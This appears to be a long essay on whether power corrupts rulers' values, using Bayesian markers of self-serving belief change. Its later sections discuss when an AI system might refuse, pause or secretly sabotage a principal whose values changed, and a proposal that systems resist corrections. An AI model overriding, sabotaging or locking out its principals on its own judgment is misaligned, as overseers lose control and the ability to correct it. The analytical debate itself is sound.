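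Self-interest explains Elizabeth Freeman's lawsuit much better than it explains the Sheffield cutlers' petition. To explain why people made sacrifices to help strangers, Cofnas has to rely on empathy, which he thinks evolved because it helped our ancestors' relatives and allies. But abolitionists won support partly by distributing drawings of conditions on slave ships, which made people feel sympathy and also showed them how the traders treated their captives. That information is a good reason to condemn the trade, whatever made people care about it. Cofnas could reply that calling it a good reason assumes the moral truth he is trying to do without. That reply matters to the debate about moral realism, but someone judging a ruler can usually take it for granted that cruelty is wrong.

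Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, thinks Cofnas has undermined only the kind of moral realism in which moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants. According to another kind, moral truths are about how people can best achieve their own ends, including those that come from sympathy. If that is right, self-interest can lead people toward moral truth. For example, the philosopher David Gauthier argues that rational people need to cooperate, and that others will freely accept only terms that treat them fairly. Oppressed people also tend to rebel, so oppression harms their rulers in the long run.

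On this view, serving people's interests would not count against moral progress. But Arvan concedes that some kings, tyrants and slaveholders may benefit from illiberal values throughout their lives. A ruler who dies rich and safe after forty years in office may have served his own ends, since the unrest may come only after his death. Arvan's theory is therefore least helpful with the people whose self-serving beliefs do the most harm, and he acknowledges that such cases raise the question of whether moral norms apply to everyone in all circumstances.

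### Anderson on power and resistance

Both sides in that debate start from the direction in which values have changed. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, suggests examining how they changed instead, because calling a change progress merely because we like the result assumes what we need to show. If people changed their minds through a process that reduces bias, or by trying out new rules and seeing how people fared under them, we have some reason to trust the result. She compares this to medical trials in which neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the real drug. The method makes wishful thinking less likely to determine the answer, though it doesn't guarantee the right one.

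Anderson considers unaccountable power a major source of bias. People who can enforce their demands find it hard to distinguish what they want from what is right. They adjust facts or principles, often without noticing, until their duties seem lighter. Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* quotes her conclusion that power "makes people morally blind".

This can happen even to well-meaning people. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet believed that slavery violated human rights. But he imagined that slaves freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could teach them to handle freedom responsibly. He therefore proposed gradual emancipation, which would have kept many people in slavery for decades. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights immediately, because their rights were being violated. Anderson thinks this contrast reveals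 his bias.

She finds a similar bias after emancipation. Freed people had families to feed and injuries to recover from, and they wanted to be their own bosses, an independence that white people admired in themselves. But when freed people worked shorter hours and grew food for themselves instead of sugar, many white abolitionists took it as a sign that they were unfit for freedom.

Argument alone did little to change slaveholders' minds. They could accept the Golden Rule, or the equality of all people before God, and still deny that either ruled out slavery. Many sincerely claimed that their slaves lived better than northern factory workers. Anderson points out that enslaved people kept escaping to the north, while free workers did not go south to become slaves. The escapes showed what slavery was like, and slaveholders could not have produced that evidence by reasoning among themselves.

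Resistance also made it harder for powerful people to ignore criticism. Enslaved people broke tools, walked off plantations and fought back against violence. Authorities in the French Caribbean and the American South responded to unrest by granting some rights, such as free Saturday afternoons and a formal way to complain about abuse. Black soldiers undermined the claim that Black people were unfit for freedom. Anderson sees the same process in the American civil rights movement, whose boycotts and protests disrupted business until white leaders negotiated. Before that, she says, defenders of segregation had been happy to talk indefinitely without changing anything.

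Her evidence better supports the claim that resistance changed what authorities and onlookers did than the claim that it changed slaveholders' convictions. The slaveholding states of the American South fought a war to keep slavery, and many former slaveholders kept defending it after the South lost.

### One case and the pull of social norms

Critics object that Anderson draws general conclusions from a single case, the end of slavery. If moral progress required resistance by those affected, the treatment of animals and future generations could never improve. Yet many countries have passed animal welfare laws. Cofnas similarly points out that concern for animals has grown even though they cannot protest.

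Anderson's evidence is broader than this objection suggests. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after emancipation. In all three, freed people helped decide what free labour would mean, and won more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them. Anderson has also studied Britain. In a lecture described in the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, she discusses John Newton, a religious man who traded in slaves without moral scruples, then looked back on it with horror once the abolitionist movement had seriously challenged the trade. But all these cases concern Atlantic slavery, so they are better evidence about how slavery ended than about moral progress in general. The example of animals shows that moral progress does not always require resistance by those affected, though resistance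 may still help when people are capable of it.

Tam objects that Anderson's account does not fit the British campaign of 1787 to 1807. Most of the campaign's members were white Britons, though a small minority were Black abolitionists such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano. Enslaved people in the colonies could not confront the British public directly. Tam also argues that the public already knew slavery was wrong. In her view, shared expectations kept people from acting on that knowledge, because a good Briton was supposed to support trade and property. Abolitionists succeeded by persuading their fellow citizens that the slave trade dishonoured a nation that prided itself on freedom.

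Tam uses an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein to show that such expectations can override interests as well as morals. Some restaurants and hotels in the segregated South would have earned more by serving everyone, but their owners feared that other white people would see them as disloyal. Some of these businesses later lobbied for the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which required their competitors to desegregate too. If Tam is right, correcting biased moral reasoning is not enough for moral progress when people already know what is right but expect one another to do something else.

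Tam's account of British opinion is less secure. Her claim that the public knew better is hard to reconcile with her quotation from Robert Bisset, a writer of the time, who said that the whole nation had agreed that Africans could be property and that even zealous defenders of English freedom never questioned it. Her argument also fits the 1807 ban on the slave trade better than it fits emancipation. Tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rose up at the end of 1831, and many historians think the revolt hastened Parliament's decision to free them.

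If most Britons already thought slavery wrong, the most expensive case in the table was more a decision to act on existing values than a change of values. That would leave even fewer clear cases of powerful people whose values changed in ways that greatly harmed their own interests.

### Gains for rulers and gains for the ruled

A self-serving change in values means something different in powerful people than in the people they rule. An enslaved woman's interest in freedom is a good reason to condemn slavery, but a ruler's wish to stay in office is not a good reason to stay. She also has to win over people who may lose by agreeing with her, so someone is likely to object if her interests have misled her. A ruler who comes to believe in long rule can act on that belief without persuading the people it harms.

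The same person can go from challenging those in power to holding power. Museveni's condemnation of leaders who overstay suited him as a rebel who had just driven out a government. His later defence of long rule suited him as president, but only this second view followed a long period in power. Likewise, the French revolutionaries' belief in equality served them when they were challenging the king, but once in power they decided that it did not extend to women.

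The elites in the table who extended the vote and the husbands who accepted property rights for wives gave up some control over other people in return for safety or a better future for their families. By contrast, a president who decides that elections are dangerous gains by keeping control.

But moral progress has sometimes increased rulers' control. Cofnas argues that strong states reduced murder and feuding by taking over the punishment of wrongs, and that most people welcomed this. A king who came to see private revenge as immoral would have had fewer armed rivals, but his subjects would also have been less likely to die in a feud.

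## How much a self-serving change tells us

A ruler whose values change in a self-serving way may have been corrupted by power or may have learned something. The change is evidence of corruption only if changes caused by corruption are self-serving more often than changes made for good reasons. Nobody has measured either frequency in rulers, so any calculation has to start from assumed figures and is mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter.

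### Warnings and reassurance

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In its odds form,

odds of corruption after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50 percent means odds of 1, or even odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the change was corrupt divided by its probability if the change was legitimate.

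If 90 percent of corrupt changes and 60 percent of legitimate ones are self-serving, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. An observer who initially thinks a change is equally likely to be corrupt or legitimate should, on learning that it is self-serving, raise the probability of corruption from 50 to 60 percent. If only 20 percent of legitimate changes are self-serving, the ratio is 4.5 and the probability rises to 82 percent.

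Doctors judge medical tests by the same ratio. On a scale in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*, a ratio between 1 and 2 means a minimal increase in the likelihood of disease, and one above 10 means a large and often conclusive increase. *Clinical classification in low back pain* counts a finding as useful for confirming a disorder only if its ratio is above 2. A marker with a ratio of 1.5 would not meet that standard. Self-serving change would meet it only if fewer than 45 percent of legitimate changes were self-serving.

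A change that goes against the person's interests is more informative than one that serves them. If every change does one or the other, then 10 percent of corrupt changes and 40 percent of legitimate ones go against those interests. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, so at even odds, seeing such a change lowers the probability of corruption from 50 to 20 percent. Seeing a self-serving change raises it only to 60 percent, because self-serving changes are common whether or not the person is corrupt. At even odds, an observer should expect 75 percent of changes to be self-serving.

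An observer's prior belief about whether power has corrupted someone often affects the conclusion more than the self-serving change does. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises a 10 percent probability of corruption to 14 percent, or an 80 percent probability to 86 percent. Two people who disagree about how far to follow Acton in presuming against the powerful will still disagree after seeing the same change.

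### Conflicts of interest in medicine

Medical researchers have measured something similar, namely how often people with a financial interest reach conclusions that suit it. Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, examined 195 drug trials and checked whether the lead researchers had financial ties to the drug's maker, such as payments from it. Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, looked at reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020), in a *Correction* to an earlier paper, give figures for reviews of artificially sweetened drinks.

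| Research | Favourable conclusions, with a financial interest | Favourable conclusions, without one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | 103 of 132 (78%) | 33 of 63 (52%) | 1.5 |
| Sugary drinks | 5 of 6 (83%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 5.0 |
| Artificially sweetened drinks | 18 of 22 (82%) | 1 of 9 (11%) | 7.4 |

People with a stake in the result reached the conclusion that suited them about equally often in all three. The ratios differ because people without a stake reached that conclusion often in the drug trials but seldom in the reviews of drinks. So the most useful thing to know about a president's new view is how often people with nothing to gain come to hold it too.

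The two larger ratios are very uncertain because they rest on 18 and 31 conclusions. All three ratios compare people who have an interest with people who have none. Some people with an interest resist it, so these are not quite the ratios an observer of rulers needs. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning clinical trials, likewise describes a conflict of interest as a risk of influence that is "not indicative of actual wrongdoing". Drug companies may also hire researchers who already believe in the drug, and failed trials may go unpublished.

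### A narrower marker

Self-serving changes include both a minister's new tolerance for low taxes on the rich and a president's new belief in presidency for life. An observer can get a much stronger warning by watching only for the belief "my own rule should continue or grow". If, for example, 50 percent of corrupt changes and 2 percent of legitimate ones take this form, it is 25 times as common among corrupt changes. An observer who started at even odds would then put the probability of corruption at about 96 percent.

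The low figure for legitimate changes is somewhat plausible, because honest reflection leads people to new views about animals, punishment or God, but seldom to the conclusion that they should have more power. But half of all corrupt changes are not self-serving either, so finding that a change isn't self-serving is only mildly reassuring.

| Marker | Assumed frequency in corrupt and legitimate changes | Even odds if present | Even odds if absent |
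|---|---|---|---|
| Any self-serving change | 90% and 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Any self-serving change | 90% and 20% | 82% | 11% |
| "My own rule should continue or grow" | 50% and 2% | 96% | 34% |

The result depends heavily on the 2 percent figure. A president near the end of her last term has to think about her own rule, so her honest changes of mind may concern it more often. If 10 percent of legitimate changes took this form, the ratio would drop to 5 and the probability to 83 percent.

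The record of term limits cannot supply the missing figures, because some presidents who tried to stay past their limits had surely wanted to from the start. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries and found that about a third of presidents at the end of their terms tried to stay. If every attempt had come from a sincere new belief in the president's own rule, the assumed rates of 50 and 2 percent would imply that power had corrupted about 65 percent of these presidents.

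Yudkowsky and Anthropic have both recommended versions of the narrow marker for checking one's own reasoning. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argues that a human being's sense that seizing power is righteous "may not be much evidence" that doing so would help anyone else. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to think and act. It says that if Claude becomes convinced that helping one entity gain outsized power would be beneficial, Claude should take this as "a strong signal" that someone has compromised or manipulated it.

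Yudkowsky blamed human evolution for the distortion. Anthropic considers other causes, including malicious users and training that leaves a model with flawed values it does not know about. Anthropic's marker also covers power for anyone, so it could detect an AI system that had come to favour rule by its owner but wanted nothing for itself.

### Runs of changes

Weak signs of corruption can add up. Suppose ten of a president's values change and all ten changes favour her. If each change independently had a 90 percent chance of favouring her if power had corrupted her, and a 60 percent chance if it hadn't, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. That raises the probability that she is corrupted from 50 percent to about 98 percent.

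This multiplication is valid only if the changes are independent. Whether a president is honest or corrupt, the direction of one change must give no clue to the direction of the next. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) criticised an expert witness for ignoring this condition at the trial of Sally Clark, an English mother charged with murdering her two babies. The witness squared the estimated chance of one cot death in a family like hers to get 1 in 73 million for two. But unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death in the same family much more likely. The mathematics magazine Plus put the chance of a first cot death at 1 in 1,303 and of a second at roughly 1 in 100, which makes the chance of both about 1 in 130,000.

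A president's changes can have a common cause too. After surviving a coup attempt, she may sincerely decide that order matters more than she had thought, and then favour a bigger army, longer terms and tighter rules for the press. All three suit her, but they follow from one change of outlook. If her ten changes came from two shifts in outlook like this, the ratio would be 1.5², or 2.25, and a probability of 50 percent would rise to just 69 percent.

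Psychologists disagree about how far a change in one belief spreads to others. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, found that when they shifted one attitude, other attitudes generally changed with it, though usually by less. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, found that a change in one attitude need not move related ones, even among political elites. *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* concludes that the experimental evidence for such spreading is weak. That makes it a little more plausible that beliefs change independently, but a survey experiment is a much smaller event than a coup attempt, and a president's views may also change together because she hears about everything from the same few advisers.

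A common cause can also make a series of self-serving changes stronger evidence of corruption. Suppose self-interest pushes all ten of a corrupt president's views in her favor 90 percent of the time, while an honest president changes her mind on ten unrelated subjects for ten separate reasons, and each change has a 60 percent chance of favoring her. Ten self-serving changes are then 0.9 / 0.6¹⁰, or about 149, times as likely from the corrupt president as from the honest one. Self-serving changes on taxation, religion, policing and the succession are therefore more suspicious than changes that all follow from a single idea.

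Critics tend to collect the convenient changes and overlook the rest, which badly distorts the result. If the changes are independent, eight that favour the president and two that go against her give a ratio of only 1.6. Critics may also point out that an honest president would have just a 0.6 percent chance of making ten convenient changes in a row. That figure is misleading on its own, because a corrupt president would have only a 35 percent chance of the same run. The Royal Statistical Society made the same point about the Clark trial, where the jury needed to compare two very unlikely explanations, two cot deaths and two murders.

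### Timing, reversals and new evidence

A self-serving change soon after a gain in power looks suspicious, but new officeholders also learn a lot quickly. A president who reads her first intelligence briefings may have good reasons to reconsider what she said as a candidate. Timing is more informative when her interests change on a known date but the evidence stays the same. For example, the case for long rule is no stronger in the year before a term limit takes effect, so if a president first accepts it that year, the timing is probably not a coincidence.

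If a leader publicly condemned long rule before taking office and now defends it, observers can at least establish that her stated view has changed. She has also shown that she knew the arguments against long rule. Because she loses some credibility by reversing herself in public, she must have had a fairly strong motive, whether a good reason or a large benefit. However, her earlier statement may have been a tactic, in which case her values never changed.

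Legitimate changes usually have a cause that the person can name, such as an event or an argument new to them. Suppose that 60 percent of corrupt changes come without anything new, compared with 20 percent of legitimate ones. The second figure isn't zero because people sometimes change their minds slowly by thinking over what they already knew. The absence of new evidence then has a ratio of 3, and multiplying by the 1.5 for a self-serving direction gives 4.5. The presence of new evidence is less reassuring than it seems, because motivated reasoners are good at finding some. It counts for more if it also persuaded people who had nothing to gain.

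These signs overlap, so an observer should not count each one as independent evidence. If a president drops her opposition to long rule just before her term ends, the change is self-serving, reverses her earlier position and comes at a suspicious time, but it is still a single event.

### False alarms about people claiming their due

The assumed 60 percent cannot be right for everyone. If a group lacks rights that it ought to have, nearly every honest change of mind about those rights will benefit its members. If 95 percent of honest changes did so, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.95, slightly below 1, and a self-serving change would not be a warning sign. A medical test's likelihood ratio also varies with the setting and the patient, according to *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer’s disease*.

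Restricting the marker to people who have gained power removes most of these false alarms, but not those about the first members of a group to reach high office. In 1974 a union and two contractors' associations, defendants in a race discrimination suit, asked Leon Higginbotham, a Black federal judge, to withdraw from the case, and he refused (Higginbotham, 1974, *Commonwealth of Pa. v. Local U. 542*). The following year a law firm wanted Constance Baker Motley, a Black woman, removed as the judge in a case about its hiring of women. She ruled that a judge's race or sex is not a disqualifying bias (LexPlug, *Blank v. Sullivan & Cromwell*), and observed that every judge on the court had a sex. A male judge would have had as much of a stake in the case as she did, but nobody would have thought to ask him to step aside.

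Nobody needed to show that either judge's values had changed, so the marker as defined here would not have applied to them. In practice, observers are less careful. *Does Diversity-Valuing Behavior Result in Diminished Performance Ratings* found that women and ethnic minority leaders who promoted diversity received worse performance ratings, while white or male leaders were not penalized for it. The study attributes the penalty to stereotypes rather than suspicion of self-interest, but an observer who applied the marker loosely would add to it. *Feminist or Paternalistic* describes research showing that people from advantaged groups are less likely to be seen as complainers when they confront prejudice. If observers discount the views of everyone with something to gain, they will often discount the people who know most about the injustice.

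### Corruption that the marker misses

Power can distort people's values in ways that don't serve their own interests. A fanatical ruler may ruin his health, his fortune and his chances of a safe retirement for a cause he could not have thought worth it without decades of unchecked power. A general may become so servile that he would die for a president who despises him. An official may come to believe that a business friend deserves the country's mines, and gain nothing from it.

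The calculation assumed that only 10 percent of corrupt changes go against self-interest. If the true figure is 30 percent, a change against self-interest lowers a 50 percent probability of corruption to 43 percent instead of 20, and a self-serving change raises it only to 54 percent. A change against self-interest looked like the stronger evidence of the two, but it is also more sensitive to this assumption. At 40 percent, neither kind of change is evidence for or against corruption.

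### Passing the test on purpose

Rulers who know that observers trust sacrifice can make sacrifices to win that trust. *Put your money where your merch is?* tested how members of disadvantaged groups judge companies that express support for them. When a company's support included something that cost it money, average ratings of its self-interest fell from 5.85 to 4.97 in one study and from 5.54 to 4.29 in another, though a third study found no clear difference. Some of those companies may have been sincere, but the result shows that a visible sacrifice can earn trust, which gives insincere people a reason to make one.

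Once corrupt rulers learn this, the sign becomes unreliable. If half of their changes now go visibly against their interests, compared with 40 percent of legitimate changes, a sacrifice is 1.25 times as likely to come from a corrupt change as from a legitimate one, so it is slight evidence of corruption. A president who gives up her salary in the year she abolishes term limits has still gained overall, so an observer should weigh everything she gains and loses from her new values before giving her credit. The sacrifice may even make her feel more entitled to stay in office, if self-licensing affects rulers as it sometimes affects students.

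The narrow marker is harder to game, because a ruler who wants to stay in power must eventually act to stay. But she can do this without saying that her own rule should continue, by defending voters' freedom to choose anyone they like or by putting a loyal substitute in office. She can also proceed in small steps, none of which looks like a claim to more power. Users can similarly split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, which is partly why Anthropic wants Claude to consider its responses as general policies.

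### What each mistake costs

Claude is supposed to think about policies by imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message. Some tasks are so dangerous that it should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse its help, while others are harmless enough to do even if most users have bad intentions. We can think about changes of values the same way, by imagining 1,000 powerful people who change their values and supposing that power has corrupted half of them.

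| Policy | False alarms | Corrupt changes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect every change | 500 | 0 |
| Suspect self-serving changes (90% and 60%) | 300 | 50 |
| Suspect only "my own rule should continue or grow" (50% and 2%) | 10 | 250 |

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the narrow marker does best, with 260 mistakes in total. Once a miss is about one and a half times as bad, the broad marker does better because it catches far more corruption. When a miss is more than four times as bad, an observer does best to suspect every change, which is close to Acton's presumption.

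Misses can do great harm when the person holds great power. Democracy Digest's *How authoritarians subvert constitutional constraints* quotes the term-limit researchers' finding that two thirds of the presidents who tried to overstay succeeded, and a country may not get another chance to remove them peacefully. But false alarms also do harm, because they penalise rulers for learning and may teach them to hide their doubts or never reconsider anything. Yudkowsky notes that every legal system has some answer to how many innocent people it may jail to catch the guilty, even if nobody has written the number down. Anyone who uses the marker has made a similar choice about how many false alarms to accept to avoid misses.

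### Whether the new view is wrong

The marker is evidence about whether power corrupted the president, but her new view could be right even if it did. Suppose the view is right in 80 percent of cases where she changed for good reasons and in 40 percent of cases where power corrupted her. If the odds of corruption are even, an observer should be 60 percent confident in the view. A broad warning that raises the probability of corruption to 60 percent lowers that confidence only to 56 percent, while a narrow warning that raises it to 96 percent lowers confidence to 42 percent. Further warnings cannot bring confidence below 40 percent without other evidence against the view itself.

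Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues faced the same gap in their work on sugary drinks. They found a link between reviews' funding and their conclusions, but acknowledged that this did not show which reviews were accurate, and that the researchers without industry money might have been the biased ones. To argue that the drinks do cause weight gain, they needed newer studies of the drinks, including the two largest and best trials in children.

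## What to do when a change looks self-serving

Suppose a president announces she has changed her mind about term limits, just as her last term is ending. Her critics suspect power has corrupted her but cannot prove it. They can ask for better evidence, have somebody else decide, make sure she gains nothing, or forbid what she wants to do regardless of her reasons. A country can combine these responses, but each will sometimes delay or block a change for the better.

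### Raising the burden of proof

The mildest response is to accept her new view only on stronger evidence. How strong it should be depends on what a mistake would cost. If H is the harm of acting on the view when it is wrong, and B is the benefit lost by rejecting it when it is right, an observer should support acting on it only if the probability that it is right exceeds

H / (H + B)

If keeping a president who ought to go is as bad as losing one who ought to stay, keeping the president makes sense only when the chance that they ought to stay is above 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 percent.

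In the invented example used earlier, an observer had 60 percent confidence in a president's new view before any warning, 56 percent if the change was self-serving, and 42 percent if the new view was that she should stay in power. To get from 60 percent to 90, the observer would need evidence that is six times as probable if the view is right as if it is wrong. That ratio would have to be seven starting from 56 percent, and more than twelve starting from 42 percent. If 50 percent confidence were enough, the observer would need further evidence only for the view that the president should stay in power, and a ratio of about 1.4 would do. The burden of proof therefore depends more on the stakes, which determine how much confidence is required, than on the warning.

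The main drawback of extra scrutiny is the time it takes, and a good new view can still pass. But a president's staff can produce arguments to meet almost any standard, so only evidence that her interests could not have produced should count. If she also judges whether she has met the standard, the motivated reasoning that changed her mind can persuade her that she has.

### Judges in their own case

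Lawyers have an old rule for this problem, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, or "nobody should be the judge in their own case". *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012) traces the rule to Roman law and quotes two arguments for it from Thomas Hobbes. The first is that people presumably act for their own benefit, so they judge their own disputes badly. The second is that even if one side could judge fairly, the other would have an equal claim to be the judge. James Madison added that interest would bias a man's judgment and quite possibly "corrupt his integrity".

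Vermeule, a legal scholar, considers the rule that no one should judge their own case a misleading half-truth, because sometimes there is no impartial judge. American federal judges rule on whether laws about their own salaries are constitutional, but handing the question to Congress would not help, because Congress passed the laws. Term limits raise the same problem. The president may have appointed the judges on the court, and members of parliament may lose their seats if she leaves office, or may want her job. The Bolivian court that found a human right to run for re-election was formally an outside judge.

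Even where an impartial judge exists, the drawbacks of using one can outweigh the benefits. People with a stake in a decision have the most reason to learn about it, so excluding them can exclude those who know most. An outside judge also gains power over whoever it judges. When the delegates who wrote the constitution in 1787 considered letting the states pay members of Congress, Alexander Hamilton objected that "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." Outsiders can also be slow. Hamilton defended the president's power to pardon rebels, even though some of them might be his allies, because a quick pardon can end a revolt and a legislature takes too long to meet.

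These reasons justify letting officials decide many things that affect them, but they only weakly support letting a president decide how long she stays in office. She can tell a court or a parliament everything she knows and let them decide. A term limit is known years in advance, so the decision isn't urgent. The worry about independence is more serious, because anyone who can end her rule can demand favours by threatening to end it.

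Vermeule points out that a country can also leave a decision with an interested party and guard against abuse another way. The delegates of 1787 let each house of Congress expel its own members, but at Madison's urging they required a two-thirds vote, so that a bare majority could not throw out its opponents. A president who wants a longer term might likewise need the approval of two thirds of parliament and of voters in a referendum. These requirements protect a country much less if her party already holds two thirds of the seats.

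### Taking away the benefit

Another way to deal with a conflict of interest is to let the interested person decide but delay or remove what they would gain. American legislators set their own pay, which Madison thought indecent. He wanted the constitution to fix it in advance, perhaps by tying it to the price of wheat. Most delegates disagreed, some because they thought no fixed standard could keep up with changing circumstances, and the constitution left the decision to Congress.

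The Twenty-seventh Amendment, ratified in 1992, delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election. Voters can respond before the change takes effect, so members who vote for a raise cannot be certain of receiving it. But if a member has a 90 percent chance of re-election, a $10,000 raise is still worth $9,000 on average. Vermeule doubts that the amendment restrains members much, because most win re-election and they can choose a safe moment to vote for a raise.

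The same idea is more powerful when applied to term limits. If a repeal benefits only later presidents, the sitting president gains nothing directly from it, so the counterfactual test can be carried out in practice. A president who has really come to believe that term limits harm the country should still want to abolish them for her successors, while one who wanted to stay should lose interest. The test is imperfect, because she may hope to rule through a loyal successor. It also means that the country will lose her even if it needs her in particular.

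Posner and Sunstein discuss a more general remedy in *Institutional Flip-Flops*. A veil of ignorance could, in principle, prevent partisan reversals. The phrase comes from Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it. Senators could come close to this by voting now on presidential powers that take effect in twelve years, because nobody can predict which party will benefit then.

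Posner and Sunstein think a veil of ignorance runs into severe problems, partly because it would deprive the people deciding of relevant information. Senators who do not know who will be president cannot consider whether that person is reckless. Some reversals also come from learning, and although a twelve-year delay would not stop anyone from learning the lesson, the country would have to wait twelve years to benefit from it.

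People can also commit themselves in advance. Before taking office, a president could publish the conditions under which she would think it right to stay longer, before she knows how much she will want to. But such a commitment does little unless someone else can enforce it. In 2001, Museveni promised to serve one last term, then released himself from the promise and ran again.

### A rule without exceptions

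Yudkowsky proposes in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* that, for the good of their group, people should never cheat to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the group.

He compares the human brain to corrupted hardware. A computer with a faulty processor cannot reliably find the fault by running more calculations, because the same processor performs them. Similarly, if human brains evolved to make taking power feel righteous, a person cannot remove the error just by thinking harder. Their belief that the country needs them will seem like a plain fact rather than an opinion that might be wrong.

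Yudkowsky's rule forbids seizing power even when doing so would be good for the group. He chose that wording because, if the rule applied only when seizing power "seems" good, ambitious people would reply that in their case it really would be. The rule sounds paradoxical coming from someone who judges actions by their consequences, but he defends it on the same grounds. People who know that their judgment is unreliable on some subject will do better by following a rule than by judging each case.

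Suppose 1,000 people are each convinced that their country would benefit if they seized power, and 50 of them are right. A rule against seizing power would prevent 950 harmful seizures and 50 beneficial ones, which is a good trade if a justified seizure does as much good as an unjustified one does harm. An exception for especially clear cases would also allow many of the harmful seizures, because many of the 950 people who are wrong would think their own cases were especially clear.

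Following the rule means giving up those 50. Museveni took power by force in 1986, and if his rebellion counts as cheating, the rule would have forbidden it even if Ugandans were much better off as a result. Philosophers make the same objection with an imaginary runaway train that will kill five people unless someone pushes one person in front of it. Yudkowsky suggests answering that humans can never be as certain as the example assumes, but he admits that this seems to him like a dodge. A reader commenting on *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* compared Yudkowsky's view to that of the philosopher R. M. Hare, who said that an imaginary archangel could work out each case perfectly, but ordinary people generally do best by following rules.

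The prohibition also fails to cover many rulers who overstay, because it forbids cheating and they stay in office legally. A president whose parliament has just removed the term limit can say she has broken no rule. A prohibition restrains her only if she cannot change what counts as cheating.

### When an AI system's principal changes

The head of government from the earlier example now wants her AI system to help her postpone an election. The system can follow her new values, keep following her old ones, or pause until someone independent has reviewed the change.

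Which is best depends on p, the probability that the change is a mistake. Suppose that helping with a mistaken change costs 10 units and refusing to help with a sound one costs 5. A review costs 1 unit in delay and reaches the wrong answer 20 percent of the time. These figures are invented, and they give the following expected costs:

- Following the new values: 10p
- Holding to the old values: 5(1 − p)
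- Pausing for review: 1 + 0.2 × [10p + 5(1 − p)] = 2 + p

| Probability that the change is a mistake | Follow new values | Hold to old values | Pause for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 44%, as after a broad warning | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 58%, as after a narrow warning | 5.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

On these figures, review is the best choice when the probability of a mistake is between about 22 and 50 percent. The system should go along with her below that range and hold to her old values above it. But if the reviewer always agrees with her, a review adds a delay without preventing any mistakes.

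A system can also hold to her old values in very different ways. If it openly declines to draft the decree, her staff can still write it, and she can try to persuade the system or replace it. If it secretly sabotages her work or locks her out of government computers, it has taken a decision about the country away from humans. If the system has misjudged her, refusing will do much less damage than sabotage, so it needs much stronger evidence before going beyond refusal.

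### Who sets the yardstick

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets its makers correct it, including by changing what it values. A forum post titled *Unconditional Corrigibility Is Dangerous* proposes that a system should accept only corrections that its original designers would have intended if they had been well enough informed. The system would keep up with changes in human values that the designers would have endorsed, and resist attempts to exploit it.

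This would protect a system against a later owner corrupted by power. But it makes the designers' values at one moment the standard for everyone afterwards, including the designers themselves. It also relies on the system's guess about what the designers would have thought with better information. If the system guesses wrongly, it will treat a needed correction as an attack.

*Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026) argues that Claude should defer more to people. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude act as a conscientious objector and openly refuse to do something it considers wrong, even if Anthropic asks. The post agrees that Claude should argue back, but says Claude should not feel free to refuse if it fails to convince the people in charge. Claude's idea of what is good may match people's ideas in familiar situations but differ badly from them in unfamiliar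 ones, which is the same worry Dai had about human values. People also may not be able to regain control once they have handed it to machines.

The post also gives an argument for the other side. If the correct morality consisted of 100 yes-or-no answers, and each person had a 10 percent chance of getting any one of them wrong, a given person's chance of getting all 100 right would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But if different people make different mistakes, a system that has learned from all of them could follow the majority on each question and do better than nearly any individual.

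This argument works better for self-serving errors than for many others. A president and her rival are each biased in their own favour, so their errors may partly cancel out in a large body of human writing. Errors that nearly everyone makes will remain, as will the errors of groups that write more than others. For instance, Condorcet's readers lived in an age of slavery and would have found few books by slaves.

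Everyone who might judge whether power has corrupted a principal has an interest in the answer. If an AI system concludes that it has and that the system should stop obeying her, the system gains freedom from constraint. A developer may want to keep a government as a customer, or may enjoy having the last word over one. The principal has the most obvious interest. Vermeule's point about cases with no impartial judge therefore applies, and the best available protection may be to split the decision. The system could have the authority to pause but not to rule, and the ruling could fall to a panel whose members the principal chose before she gained power and cannot now dismiss.

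### Advisers that supply justifications on demand

AI systems may also help change their principals' values. A president once had to wait for her advisers to think of a reason for her to stay in office. An AI adviser can write twenty in a minute, and she can keep asking until one convinces her.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Among other things, they looked for people handing over moral judgments to Claude. To protect privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations, then summarised groups of similar ones.

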